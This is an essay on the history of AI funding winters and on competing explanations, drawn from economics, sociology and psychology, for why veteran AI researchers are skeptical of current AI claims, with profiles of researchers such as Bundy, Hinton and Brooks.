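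Waldrop raised a different subject, the public's fears about computers, which he had found to be as strong as its hopes. He urged researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue", just as physicists were expected to think about arms control. He listed fears of surveillance, lost jobs and helplessness, but not extinction. The other panelists had come to discuss whether AI would keep its funding, and none of them took up his suggestion.

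### How the story changed in the retelling

Marvin Minsky was not on the panel, though later accounts often say that he gave the warning. His name appears once in McDermott and colleagues' transcript, where Waldrop mentions that he and Minsky had both been at a seminar organized by Isaac Asimov that week. One widely copied account, repeated for instance in the blog post *AI winter* (2021), says that Schank and Minsky told the business community that enthusiasm had spiraled out of control. Another version pairs Schank with John McDermott, who had argued the opposite.

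The copied account also describes a chain reaction that starts with pessimism among AI researchers and spreads to the press and then to funders. Schank's sequence started with disappointed companies, and he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". If researchers' own pessimism were the trigger, as in the copied version, they would have a reason to keep it to themselves.

Even careful writers have simplified the story. Mitchell quotes McDermott's worst case at length as a "warning" but leaves out his remark that he thought it unlikely. Shwartz writes that Stuart Russell's AI course at Berkeley shrank from 900 students in the mid-1980s to 25 in 1990. Russell gave the figure of 900 for the time when he wrote *Human Compatible*, so Shwartz presents thirty years of growth as a sudden collapse. Such accounts make the winter seem more predictable and more severe than it was.

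### Changing the name of the work

The renaming McDermott imagined had begun before the bust. A man from a Fortune 50 company told the 1984 panel that his four-person AI group was "trying to drop the term 'AI'" and already preferred "knowledge systems" to "expert systems". He called this expectation management. Schank said he would be happier if the company simply claimed to have smart programmers working on hard problems. A mathematician in the audience, who remembered his field's glut of doctorates in the late 1960s, told young researchers they could always call themselves computer scientists.

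After the bust, the label "artificial intelligence" could damage a career. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, was advised not to use the words on her job applications. Senator describes grant proposals that replaced the term with substitutes such as "machine intelligence", "automated cognition", "decision support" or "optimization". People could learn to avoid the term from this kind of advice, or by seeing which applications succeeded, without knowing why the expert-system companies had failed.

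The habit was still familiar in 2005, when John Markoff of the New York Times reported on a robot car race across the Nevada desert in *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People*. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in under seven hours. Markoff recalled that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being taken for dreamers.

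Some of the new names reflected real differences in the work. Machine-learning researchers drew on statistics and aimed at particular tasks, so they had a technical reason as well as a reputational one to distinguish their work from the AI of the 1980s. Neural-network researchers had even less choice, because the field's own definition of AI excluded their work.

Researchers were penalized more for talking about human-level AI than for using the name "artificial intelligence". People reacted with disbelief when Shane Legg mentioned human-level AI, but in 2008 he still predicted that it would arrive in the mid-2020s. Others who shared his view may have kept it to themselves, and nobody can count them from the published record.

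### Doubting a claim and fearing its consequences

People avoid large claims about AI for at least two reasons. Some think the claims are false. Others fear that the claims, even if true, will raise expectations and lead to the next funding cut. Outsiders can have trouble telling these reasons apart, and many researchers probably have both.

Sincere caution ought to change with the evidence. Hans Moravec, who had worked on autonomous vehicles since the 1970s, told Markoff that "decades of disappointing experimental results" had persuaded many informed observers that the problems would remain unsolved for decades more. "But now everyone knows differently," he said after the desert race. By his account, people had doubted the robots because of their past results and changed their minds when the robots performed well enough.

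Protective caution can survive a change of mind. Suppose a researcher gives probability *p* to human-level AI arriving within twenty years. Saying so in public brings a benefit *b* if it turns out right and a cost *c* if it turns out wrong. Speaking is worthwhile only if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (b + c).

If being wrong in public does four times as much harm as being right does good, researchers should endorse a claim only when they think it is at least 80% likely. A researcher whose estimate rises from 10% to 70% will stay silent throughout, and colleagues won't see the change. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever being wrong in public does a lot of harm. An anonymous questionnaire removes most of that harm, so people who are only protecting the field should give earlier dates there than at a conference, while people who sincerely doubt the claim should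 give the same answer in both places.

A failed promise also harms people who did not make it. A founder who oversells a product keeps the investment, at least for a while, but if the field's reputation collapses, everyone else's grants shrink too. That gives researchers a reason to discourage each other's bold claims even when they privately agree with them. Hype could still be common despite this norm because the rewards of a bold promise go to the person who makes it.

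### The norm during the deep-learning boom

Yann LeCun warned in about 2013 that hype had repeatedly killed AI. He had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and deep learning was then starting to succeed on a large scale. The warning makes most sense as caution from a veteran who saw a boom coming and did not want its promoters to ruin it, rather than as doubt about the technique he had spent his career on.

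Younger researchers recognized the worry too. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who entered the field during the deep-learning boom and had not worked through an AI winter, posted excerpts from the 1984 panel in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019). He thought much of it could have been written 35 years later and that it described "the feelings of many an AI researcher today". One blog post cannot show how common this reaction was, but it shows that a person could share the veterans' unease by reading about it.

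In March 2025 the AAAI, now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published a report on the future of AI research. One of its seventeen topics was "AI Perception vs Reality", in a chapter chaired by the veteran roboticist Rodney Brooks. AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) presented a video discussion of the topic the following January. The field's main scientific society was now officially addressing the gap between what people believed about AI and what it could do, alongside technical subjects such as reasoning and agents. Oren Etzioni and Stuart Russell, who have taken opposite sides over superintelligence, were both among the report's authors. They may not agree with every line of the chapter, but concern about hype evidently did not divide the group in the way that AI risk does.

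Senator draws the traditional lesson most directly, writing that "the most obvious" lesson of the expert-systems bust is that researchers should be careful about their claims. He thinks today's researchers have little awareness of earlier busts, and he counts paper titles to show how quickly their attention has shifted. The number of papers at the AAAI's conference with titles mentioning large language models, the technology behind chatbots, rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025.

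Senator's history only partly supports the lesson. He says that excitement overrode careful analysis and "resulted in an AI Winter", but he also describes the familiar problems with maintenance and Lisp machines, and says customers did not want software tools that came without the knowledge to fill them. More modest claims would have reduced the disappointment without fixing the products.

Senator advises care about claims, but he does not argue that the new ones are false. He sets aside the debate over whether language models can reason, and says a boom can end in disillusionment, in a slow return to realism, or in what he calls "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He hopes for realism and thinks it the most likely outcome, but he finds an explosion "not inconceivable". He also does not rule out that larger models could reach human-level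 AI, and he names a superhuman intelligence that threatens humanity as the danger of that outcome.

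## How could a funding collapse shape what someone believes decades later?

The expert-systems bust began nearly forty years ago, and every veteran has since seen a great deal of other evidence about AI. The bust can explain what a veteran thinks in 2026 only if something has sustained its influence. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have described several ways this could happen, mostly without AI in mind. They disagree about whether the influence fades and who feels it most.

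### Investors who lived through bad returns

The best measurements come from household finance. According to folklore, Americans who lived through the Great Depression avoided the stock market for the rest of their lives. Standard economic models don't predict this, because anyone can look up the returns of the 1930s, and the years a person lived through should count no more than earlier years. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) tested whether the folklore was true.

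The published version of *Depression Babies* uses the Survey of Consumer Finances, a repeated survey of American households, from 1960 to 2007. Malmendier and Nagel took four measures of risk-taking from it: how willing people said they were to take financial risks, whether they owned stocks, whether they owned bonds, and how much of their ready money they kept in stocks. For each household they then listed the market's return in every year since the head of the household was born, and combined these into one weighted average. The weight of a year is

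d^λ / (1^λ + 2^λ + … + n^λ),

where d is the distance of that year from the start of the person's experience and n is the number of years so far. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. If λ is 0, every year counts equally. If λ is positive, recent years count for more, and if it is negative, early years do.

Malmendier and Nagel estimated both λ, which sets the shape of the weights, and the strength of the effect from the data. Their estimates of λ range from about 1 to nearly 2, depending on the version of the study and the measure of risk-taking, but recent years always get more weight. People who had experienced poor stock returns were less willing to take risks, less likely to own stocks, and more pessimistic about future returns.

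Older people were more cautious than the young in some periods but not in others. In the 1960s, the average stock returns older people had experienced still included the Depression, while the young had known mostly good years. By the early 1980s the young had experienced worse returns, and the gap in stock ownership between the two groups had changed accordingly. A person's experienced return also changes from one survey to the next, which let Malmendier and Nagel control for age and calendar year at the same time. This is much harder to do with surveys of AI researchers.

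In the crash of 2008, American stocks lost about 36% after inflation. Compared with an average year, this lowered the experienced return of a 30-year-old by about 3 percentage points and that of a 60-year-old by about half as much, because the older person had more other years to offset it. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that this would reduce stock ownership by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds, of whom only about 20% owned stocks, and by 3 points among 60-year-olds. The crash made up 6.7% of the 30-year-old's experience in 2009. Its share falls to 3.8% by age forty and 1.7% by sixty, so most of the effect is gone after thirty years. (With λ = 1, the formula gives 6.7%, 3.7% and 1.6%.)

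This evidence supports the generational account in one respect. Malmendier and Nagel counted the market's returns whether or not the household had owned stocks, so living through a bad period seems to affect even people who lost nothing. A veteran might have learned from the bust without losing a grant or a job, which matters because so few lost either.

They also found that poor returns on stocks or bonds put people off that asset but not the other. By analogy, somebody who watched expert systems fail should distrust expert systems, and perhaps other programs built from hand-written rules. It is much less obvious that they should distrust neural networks, which work differently and which the AI field of the early 1980s had mostly rejected. The finding therefore fits poorly with the third link in the chain, which requires a distrust of *any* technology called AI.

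Like veteran AI researchers, central bankers are experts, and their own experience of inflation apparently still influences their decisions. In *The making of hawks and doves* (2021), Malmendier, Nagel and Yan studied every member since 1951 of the committee that sets American interest rates. They estimated what each member would forecast based on the inflation of his or her own lifetime, and these forecasts helped to predict the members' votes, the tone of their speeches and their official projections. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in *Does lifetime experience influence FOMC votes?* (2016) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the probability of a dissenting vote for tighter policy rose by about a third when a member's experience-based forecast was one standard deviation higher.

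That is a substantial effect on people with large research staffs and decades of data. But dissents are a minority of the committee's votes, so even after a rise of a third, most members still vote with the majority. The comparison with AI is also limited, because inflation was the same quantity in 1975 and 2005, while an expert system and a large language model have little in common beyond being called AI.

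### The same formula applied to AI researchers

Nobody has estimated λ for AI researchers, so this illustration assumes a value of 1.5. Year 1 is the year a researcher enters the field, and only completed years count. A year scores −1 if results in AI fell short of the claims people were making, and +1 if they kept up. By the conventional dates, 1975–79 and 1987–2011 score −1, while 1980–86 and every year from 2012 score +1.

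Take someone who entered in 2008 and looks back at the start of 2016. The four bad years, 2008 to 2011, have weights of 1, 2.8, 5.2 and 8, which add up to 17.0. The four good years have weights of 11.2, 14.7, 18.5 and 22.6, which add up to 67.0. The weighted experience is therefore (67.0 − 17.0) / 84.0, or about +0.59, although good and bad years are equal in number. The same calculation gives these results for other entrants:

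| Year of entry | Weighted experience in 2016 | Weighted experience in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| 1984 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| 1990 | −0.33 | +0.40 |
| 2008 | +0.59 | +0.94 |
| 2012 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

In 2016 the generational account looks right, because everyone who entered before the bust has a negative record and those who entered with deep learning have a perfect one. By 2026 the veterans' records have turned positive too. For the 1975 entrant, the years 1975–79 now carry about 0.4% of the total weight, so whether historians accept a first winter hardly affects the result. The five years after the bust began, 1987–91, carry about 4%, while 2021–25 carry 23%.

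The result for the 1975 entrant depends somewhat on λ. At λ = 1 the figure for 2026 is only +0.03, and if all years count equally it is −0.18, because thirty of the fifty-one years were bad. Even so, a veteran who learned from experience as investors do should not be deeply distrustful now. They would still be less confident than a newcomer, but their confidence in AI would have risen a good deal since 2016, and by more than the newcomer's, which had less room to change. Nagel (2026), in *Experiences, Expectations, and Asset Prices*, argues more generally that experience-based learning predicts differences between age groups that shift as new results come in. A gap that stayed the same for decades would count against this explanation.

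Surprisingly, the 1990 entrant, who never saw a boom collapse, had by 2016 seen a record nearly as poor as the veterans', simply from working through two decades in which AI disappointed. If living through lean years is enough to make someone skeptical, there is no reason to expect a break in opinion around 1988, and slump entrants and veterans should be about equally skeptical. The same would be expected if skepticism spread as a professional norm, so finding the two groups equally skeptical in a survey would not show which explanation is right.

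The scoring is the weakest part of the exercise. It treats a year as good or bad for everyone, but people who lived through the same year may disagree about what happened in it. If the 1975 entrant regards everything since 2012 as another oversold boom and scores those years −1, the weighted experience in 2026 falls from +0.15 to −0.95. The change comes entirely from how the veteran judges recent AI, so that judgment, whatever produced it, affects the result far more than the distant memory of 1987 does.

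### First impressions

If the winters still matter a great deal, then, they probably do so by some means other than a running average. One possibility is that early experiences leave a permanent imprint. The classic source for this idea is *The Problem of Generations* (1927) by Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist. Mannheim denied that people add up their experiences over a lifetime. He thought that early impressions settle into a "natural view of the world", and that later experiences get their meaning from confirming or contradicting it. According to Mannheim, even someone who spends the rest of life rejecting that first view remains under its influence.

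This would explain the veteran who scores every year since 2012 as −1. Someone whose picture of AI formed around overselling and collapse would see a run of successes as the lead-up to another collapse. More good results would not change their mind, because each one would confirm the pattern.

Imprinting, however, poses a problem for the generational account, because it gives the most weight to a researcher's earliest experience, which for many veterans was a boom. A negative λ roughly models this. With λ = −1, a researcher's second year counts half as much as the first, and the tenth year counts a tenth as much. The 1975 entrant then has a weighted experience of −0.50 in 2026, which looks like lasting distrust. But the 1984 entrant, who arrived when companies were hiring anyone with a little AI training, has +0.03, and the 1990 entrant has by far the lowest figure, −0.77. If first impressions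 last, the field's strongest skeptics should be people who entered during a slump, and veterans who joined during the expert-systems boom should be noticeably more hopeful.

A doctorate may also come too late to leave this sort of impression. Mannheim thought people begin to reflect independently at about seventeen. He cited a linguist's finding that spoken dialect is fixed by about twenty-five as a sign of when a person's basic outlook stops changing. A doctoral student of twenty-three is near the end of that period, and the deepest layer of the student's outlook formed in childhood.

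Mannheim distinguished memories that people acquire for themselves from memories they take over from others, and thought only the first kind "really 'sticks'". On that view, a young researcher who reads about the 1984 panel may accept its lesson without being much affected by it. Yet Mannheim also held that the most important part of what passes between generations is what nobody deliberately teaches. Attitudes that still work "seep in" without teacher or pupil noticing. A supervisor may therefore pass on more skepticism by wincing at the phrase "human-level AI" than by lecturing about the Lighthill report.

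Mannheim did not expect people of the same generation to agree. From about 1800 on, some young Germans became romantic conservatives and others rationalist liberals. He counted them as one generation because they were responding to the same events, and called the two camps separate "generation units". Applied to AI, this suggests that the winters gave veterans a shared preoccupation with promises and respectability, but that they could draw opposite conclusions from it. Nilsson, who scolded his colleagues for timidity, would then be as much a product of the winters as any skeptic. This version fits the record better than a uniform shift toward doubt, but it loses most of the account's predictive power, because a theory that allows either response can't explain why a particular veteran is skeptical.

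Mannheim also did not think that old people are naturally conservative. He called the assumption that youth is progressive and age conservative about as false as an assumption can be, and he pointed out that when society changes quickly, the oldest can adapt better than the generation in the middle, which may not yet be ready to give up its original approach. His essay contains no measurements, and he exempted the exact sciences from his argument that teachers and pupils face different problems. Whether AI is an exact science is debatable. Its theorems qualify, but a forecast of where the field will be in thirty years has more in common with the political outlooks Mannheim wrote about.

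### The hot stove effect

Both of these theories assume that veterans saw the same later evidence as everyone else, but they may not have, because a bad experience can lead people to stop looking. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards refuses to sit even on a cold one. Because the cat avoids all stoves, it never learns that most are cold most of the time.

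The effect can occur without trauma or faulty reasoning. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, explains it with restaurants. People go back to the ones they liked and avoid the ones they didn't. If a good restaurant has an off night, the diner doesn't return and so never learns that it is good. If a bad one has a lucky night, the diner returns and soon discovers the mistake. Overly negative impressions therefore tend to last longer than overly positive ones.

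*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that people can form biased beliefs about something if they look at it less after poor results, even if they don't avoid it altogether. In one example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average of the first two results is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The learner then averages all the results.

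Suppose a learner's first two results average +1. They add up to 2, so after ten further tries the expected average is 2/12, or about 0.17, and little of the early good luck remains. If the first two results average −1 instead, the expected average after one further try is −2/3, which preserves most of the early bad luck. Although good and bad starts are equally likely and every learner calculates correctly from the results they have, the final average over many learners is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average.

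Learners who use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, do somewhat better because they account for how little they have seen. Their beliefs are right on average, but Denrell proves that under ordinary assumptions, most of them end up with estimates that are too low if they look less at whatever disappointed them. A minority whose estimates are too high balance the average.

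AI's sponsors have sometimes behaved like these learners. After the ALPAC report, the American government funded very little machine translation research for about twenty years, so it got very little new evidence on whether the technology could work. DARPA dropped speech recognition in 1976, but tried again in 1984 and discovered it had been too pessimistic. A researcher who turned from general intelligence to narrow tools after the bust would similarly have learned more about narrow tools than about general intelligence. Denrell and March add that the bias weakens when people learn slowly or remember past results less reliably. By that reasoning, the short memories Hanson complained of at AIhub can be useful, because a field that has forgotten why it dropped an idea may pick it up again.

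It is hard to explain what veterans believe today by the hot stove effect, because nobody has to run an experiment to learn that AI has improved. Researchers publish their results, and a skeptic can try a chatbot in a minute. The bias also shrinks where people can watch each other. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found, with computer models and an online experiment, that learning from others helped people make better decisions even when most of them were too wary of risk. The effect probably explains more about what veterans chose to work on than about what they think of systems they see every day. It could still shape their beliefs where the evidence takes effort to reach. A veteran who decided in the 1990s that talk of superintelligence was for cranks may never have read the arguments about its dangers, and would not learn them from headlines about new capabilities.

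The hot stove effect also applies only if the early impression was too low. If the first results were a fair sample, researchers who pay less attention to later work miss little. Whether their distrust was mistaken is a separate question.

### People who have seen only success

The same argument applies to researchers who came later. Someone who entered the field in 2012 has a weighted experience of +1.00 in every year, whatever the value of λ. If a veteran's doubt is suspect because it reflects the years they happened to live through, a newcomer's confidence is suspect for the same reason. Malmendier and Nagel's young investors of the 1960s also drew on an unrepresentative sample, since they had never known a depression.

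The newcomers' confidence should be easier to shake, for the same reason that the 2008 crash affected younger investors more. Suppose that AI had fallen well short of the claims made for it in 2026. The 2012 entrant's record would drop from +1.00 to about +0.69, and the 1975 entrant's from +0.15 to +0.09. The 1975 entrant has already seen many bad years, so one more makes little difference.

The hot stove effect is less likely to leave newcomers with a lasting bias, because enthusiasts keep using AI and working on it, and will eventually find out if they expect too much. But Denrell's result depends on later outcomes being a fair sample. In a boom that lasts fourteen years they may not be, since a researcher can use the technology every day of a career without learning anything about how booms end.

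Reading about earlier failures could make up for not having lived through them, but Mannheim would have expected it to do little, because the memories come from other people. Malmendier and Nagel's results also suggest this, since they would not have found an effect of living through the Depression if reading about it affected people just as much.

Past experience can explain younger researchers' confidence as well as veterans' skepticism, so it can account for their disagreement without showing who is right. People usually use it to explain only the veterans' views, as though confidence were the natural response to the evidence and only doubt needed explaining.

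### "One funeral at a time"

An even more general theory would explain veterans' skepticism without the winters. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins when "its opponents eventually die" and a generation grows up that is used to it, a remark usually shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time". If older scientists resist new ideas in every field, veteran AI researchers would be slow to accept deep learning and its possible consequences even if AI funding had grown steadily since 1956.

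In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's remark against the reception of Darwin's theory. According to the medical-humanities journal Hektoen International, the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when the *Origin of Species* appeared, to 1869. Among the large majority who accepted evolution by 1869, a scientist's age in 1859 made no difference to how quickly they did so. The few who still rejected it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than the rest. The journal's summary that age had no influence on whether the scientists accepted evolution is therefore slightly too strong.

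Hektoen International also reports a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones, which counts even more against Planck's claim. Both theories turned out to be right and had a mass of evidence behind them, so these cases show how scientists respond to new ideas that are well supported. Forecasts about human-level AI or its dangers are a different kind of claim, and age might matter more where the evidence leaves more room for judgment.

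In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's claim that new scientific ideas prevail as their opponents die. From a list of 12,935 elite American life scientists, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61. They used software that compares the content of articles, regardless of who wrote or cited them, to find the small subfields in which each scientist had worked. They then compared how those subfields changed after the death with how similar subfields changed when their leading scientists had lived.

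After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. The newcomers' articles drew on different earlier literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers mostly came from other fields rather than from among the star's rivals in the subfield. There was little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep them out. Outsiders seem to have preferred not to challenge a famous person in that person's own subfield.

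This is good evidence that eminent scientists affect what *other people* work on. Azoulay and colleagues measured publications and funding, not opinions, so their results don't show whether the stars had closed minds. The newcomers may not have been young. The study covers ordinary progress in biomedicine, and Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying the results to fields that organize their research differently. They also write that the claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary idea has had "little empirical support" whenever anyone has tested it.

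Age may affect what scientists try more than what they accept. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 to see which ones built on recent ideas. Papers by younger researchers did so more often. But the papers most likely to try something new had a young first author and an experienced last author, who in biomedicine is usually the head of the laboratory. Many older scientists were evidently willing to put their names, and probably their grants, behind their students' new ideas.

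The closest parallel in AI to the pattern Azoulay and colleagues found may be the return of neural networks, which researchers revived in the 1980s, mostly under other names and outside the areas that the field's leaders dominated. But the rule-based approach lost its customers while its champions were still alive, so the revival did not have to wait for their deaths. Some of the people who kept working on neural networks until they succeeded after 2012 were also veterans themselves.

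## What reasons do veteran researchers give, and which veterans are not skeptics?

Alan Bundy and Geoffrey Hinton were both young researchers at Edinburgh when the Lighthill report came out, and both watched the collapse that followed. Bundy now thinks worry about superintelligence is mostly nonsense, while Hinton considers controlling it the most urgent problem in AI.

### Bundy and Hinton at Edinburgh

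Alan Bundy finished a doctorate in mathematical logic in 1971 and moved to Edinburgh to work on programs that prove theorems. In Archives of IT's *Alan Bundy Full Interview Transcript* (2020), he recalls that his department had six permanent staff before the Lighthill report and four after it. The abstract of his 2019 talk *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* mentions "vivid memories" of the period and describes a drastic cut in AI funding "across the World", a bigger collapse than the historical record supports.

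Of the researchers here, Bundy comes closest to applying the whole generational account to himself. When the Archives of IT interviewer brought up AI winters, Bundy blamed "over-expectation", starting with the goals that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon expected to reach in ten years. He said industry leaders now do most of the exaggerating. His example was Elon Musk's worry about the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, and he called such worries "mostly a lot of nonsense". He evidently counts warnings about AI as hype too.

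He had drawn on the same memory in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), where he wrote that he had "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect the latest one to succeed where others had failed. Apart from that sentence, the article makes a technical argument. Bundy thinks intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which AI could overtake people. Each of the successful systems he lists did one thing brilliantly and was useless for anything else. AlphaGo, for example, beat a world champion at Go but needed a person to move its pieces.

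Bundy thinks the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. People assume that a program with one impressive skill must be clever in general, and then rely on it where it fails. A program that diagnoses heart disease might mistake a cancer for an odd kind of heart disease. In the 1980s he campaigned on similar grounds against an American plan for space-based missile defense. The system would have had to act within seconds, and a false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

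Bundy wrote the article in 2016 and gave the interview in early 2020. His point about narrowness is much weaker now that a single language model can write software, discuss a diagnosis and solve open mathematical problems. His warning about misplaced trust has held up better, since people have even more reason to overtrust a system with many skills.

Bundy also stayed ambitious about what machines can do after the Lighthill cuts. He says being told that something can't be automated is "like a red rag to a bull". After Roger Penrose gave a talk in Edinburgh about a geometrical proof that he thought no machine could produce, Bundy started a project to automate reasoning with diagrams.

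Hinton arrived in 1972 and, if anything, had a harder time. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said the report "pretty much destroyed AI in Britain" and that there were no AI jobs when he was writing his thesis. His friend Mark Steedman had to take a post in psychology. Hinton completed his doctorate in 1978, according to the University of Toronto, and later spent time at a psychology unit in Cambridge, which he describes as the kind of place people had to go to do AI.

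Yet Hinton says he basically agrees with Lighthill. As he tells it, John McCarthy believed that symbolic programs could compute anything computable, and Lighthill answered that they could not do it efficiently. Hinton thinks Lighthill was right if one assumed, as was reasonable at the time, that computers would not become a million times faster. He blames the collapse more on a bad method than on exaggerated promises, so the account's second link does not hold in his case.

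Hinton's colleagues gave him a different reason for distrust. He says everybody at Edinburgh except David Willshaw told him neural networks were a waste of time. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had just given up on them, and Hinton kept asking for six more months to make them work. Other students told him that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved the approach hopeless, although their 1969 proofs covered only networks with one layer of adjustable connections. Researchers also assumed for years that deeper networks would get stuck on poor solutions, and Hinton says nobody checked. This history might well make him slow to accept an expert's assurance that something cannot happen, though he does not say this is why he worries about AI.

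Even if he did, it would be weak evidence. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Bundy's remark about hype cycles shows that he finds the history persuasive, but not that he would have thought otherwise if Lighthill's report had been more favorable.

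### Rodney Brooks and the speed of technology

Rodney Brooks cites past booms more often than any other famous veteran. He became an AI graduate student in January 1976 and received his doctorate from Stanford in 1981. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he writes that he has seen "a lot of hype and crash cycles" and that the present one "is the craziest".

His later essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* builds on this to argue that people make bad forecasts because they confuse different time scales. For instance, they expect a technology to spread as fast as the excitement about it. In Brooks's account, a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can spread within months. Software typically needs twenty years or more to reach wide use, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the world's economy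 takes over fifty years.

When a reader asked in the comments whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered, "There is no reason to assume that this time is different". He accused the reader of wanting to live at a special moment and offered no evidence about how fast AI was spreading. His answer was almost purely hype aversion, because he judged the suggestion by its resemblance to earlier mistakes.

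But the collapse of expert systems is only one item on his list of those mistakes, alongside blockchain, the metaverse, IBM's Watson and nanotechnology. Most of these disappointments came long after the bust, and several are recent enough for a thirty-year-old to remember. The bust also doesn't seem to have harmed Brooks much. He made his name in the 1980s with simple robots inspired by insects and helped found iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, in 1990.

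Brooks's personal experience may matter more, because he used to pitch humanoid robots himself and knows how convincing the pitch can sound. He started building them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, and he reproduces a slide from a talk he gave in 1998 that he considers much the same sales pitch that humanoid-robot companies use today.

Most of his writing about the robots concerns engineering. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data to teach robots to use their hands, and that their training methods ignore the forces and inertia of real bodies. He says large language models produce something that sounds like an answer, and recalls that ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using software functions that did not exist. He grants that coding assistants have made "real progress". Anyone can check these points without having worked in AI in 1987,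 and a robot with skillful hands would refute some of them. Since 2018 he has also published dated predictions and scored them, most recently in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

Brooks's temperament may also contribute to his skepticism. In *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Tim Fernholz quotes him saying in a 1997 film that he likes to find something everyone is assuming "and negate that thing". Someone with this habit would probably dissent from any boom. In the 1980s he rejected the assumption that a robot needs a detailed internal map of the world. Today he rejects large models and humanoid robots, which most of the industry believes in.

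### Skeptics with other reasons

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former president of the AAAI, took his doctorate in 1984, at the height of the expert-systems boom. He refused to take part in a large survey about AI's future. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. He doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and he wanted funding for people to study each one. He did not mention past booms, and his complaint about poor method does not depend on having lived through one.

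Oren Etzioni began his doctorate shortly before the bust and finished in 1991. When he remarked that Nick Bostrom's talk had contained no data, he was only asking for evidence. Vincent Conitzer, not Etzioni, cited the AI winters to explain the laughter. Etzioni later polled the AAAI's elected Fellows about superintelligence.

Melanie Mitchell uses the history of AI mainly to find out why forecasts go wrong. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* describes the cycle of booms and winters, then identifies four mistakes in reasoning. One is to treat success on a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. Another is to assume that whatever people find easy will also be easy for machines. Her doubts about current systems are technical. According to the Bayes Centre's *The reality of Generative AI*, she and Gary Marcus argue that language models do not explicitly build world models, meaning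 internal representations of things and how they relate.

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University is known as a historian of AI's disappointments, but he fits the account less neatly than that suggests. He began his doctorate after the expert-systems boom had ended and received it in 1992, so he counts as a slump entrant. In a Communications of the ACM column, Thomas Haigh repeats Wooldridge's story of telling a colleague that he planned to write about AI "through failed ideas". She replied that it was "going to be a bloody long book then". In the book, published in 2020, Wooldridge is doubtful about the singularity. He has studied how the boom ended, and he is about as doubtful as many people who worked through it.

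Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, draws most directly on personal memory. In 1984 he left graduate school for Silicon Valley, drawn by reports of great progress in AI, and he worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA until 1993. His doctorate, from 1997, is in social science rather than AI. His 2016 blog post *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* reaches the same conclusion as the generational account.

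Even Hanson adds arguments that do not depend on memory. In the post he said that most companies interested in advanced machine learning would gain more from cleaning up their data and applying simple statistics. He has also asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved toward human-level ability in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

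Hanson had most of these answers by 2012, so the twenty years they describe include much of the slump and none of the deep-learning boom. His method extrapolates from one generation's experience of slow progress to forecast the next few centuries. A winter could plausibly affect researchers' timelines in this way even if they weren't bitter about lost funding. The same method should give a shorter forecast once researchers are looking back on twenty years of faster progress.

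### Veterans who became worried

Stuart Russell, who received his doctorate in 1986, turned to the dangers of AI gradually. The first edition of his standard AI textbook, written with Peter Norvig and published in the middle of the slump, included a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. He began warning the public in 2013, before language models were impressive. His main concern is that researchers build machines to pursue fixed objectives, and people are bad at stating objectives completely. A more capable machine would do more damage with a badly chosen objective. This concern is separate from whether the current boom will last.

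Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind much faster. He is a cognitive scientist with a 1975 doctorate in physics who spent decades studying how people make analogies. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, which Deep Blue disproved in 1997. As late as 2022, he was publishing examples of a language model's nonsense to show how little it understood. Then he saw AI systems do things he had thought were far off. In a 2023 interview, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he was terrified because he expected AI to eclipse humanity soon.

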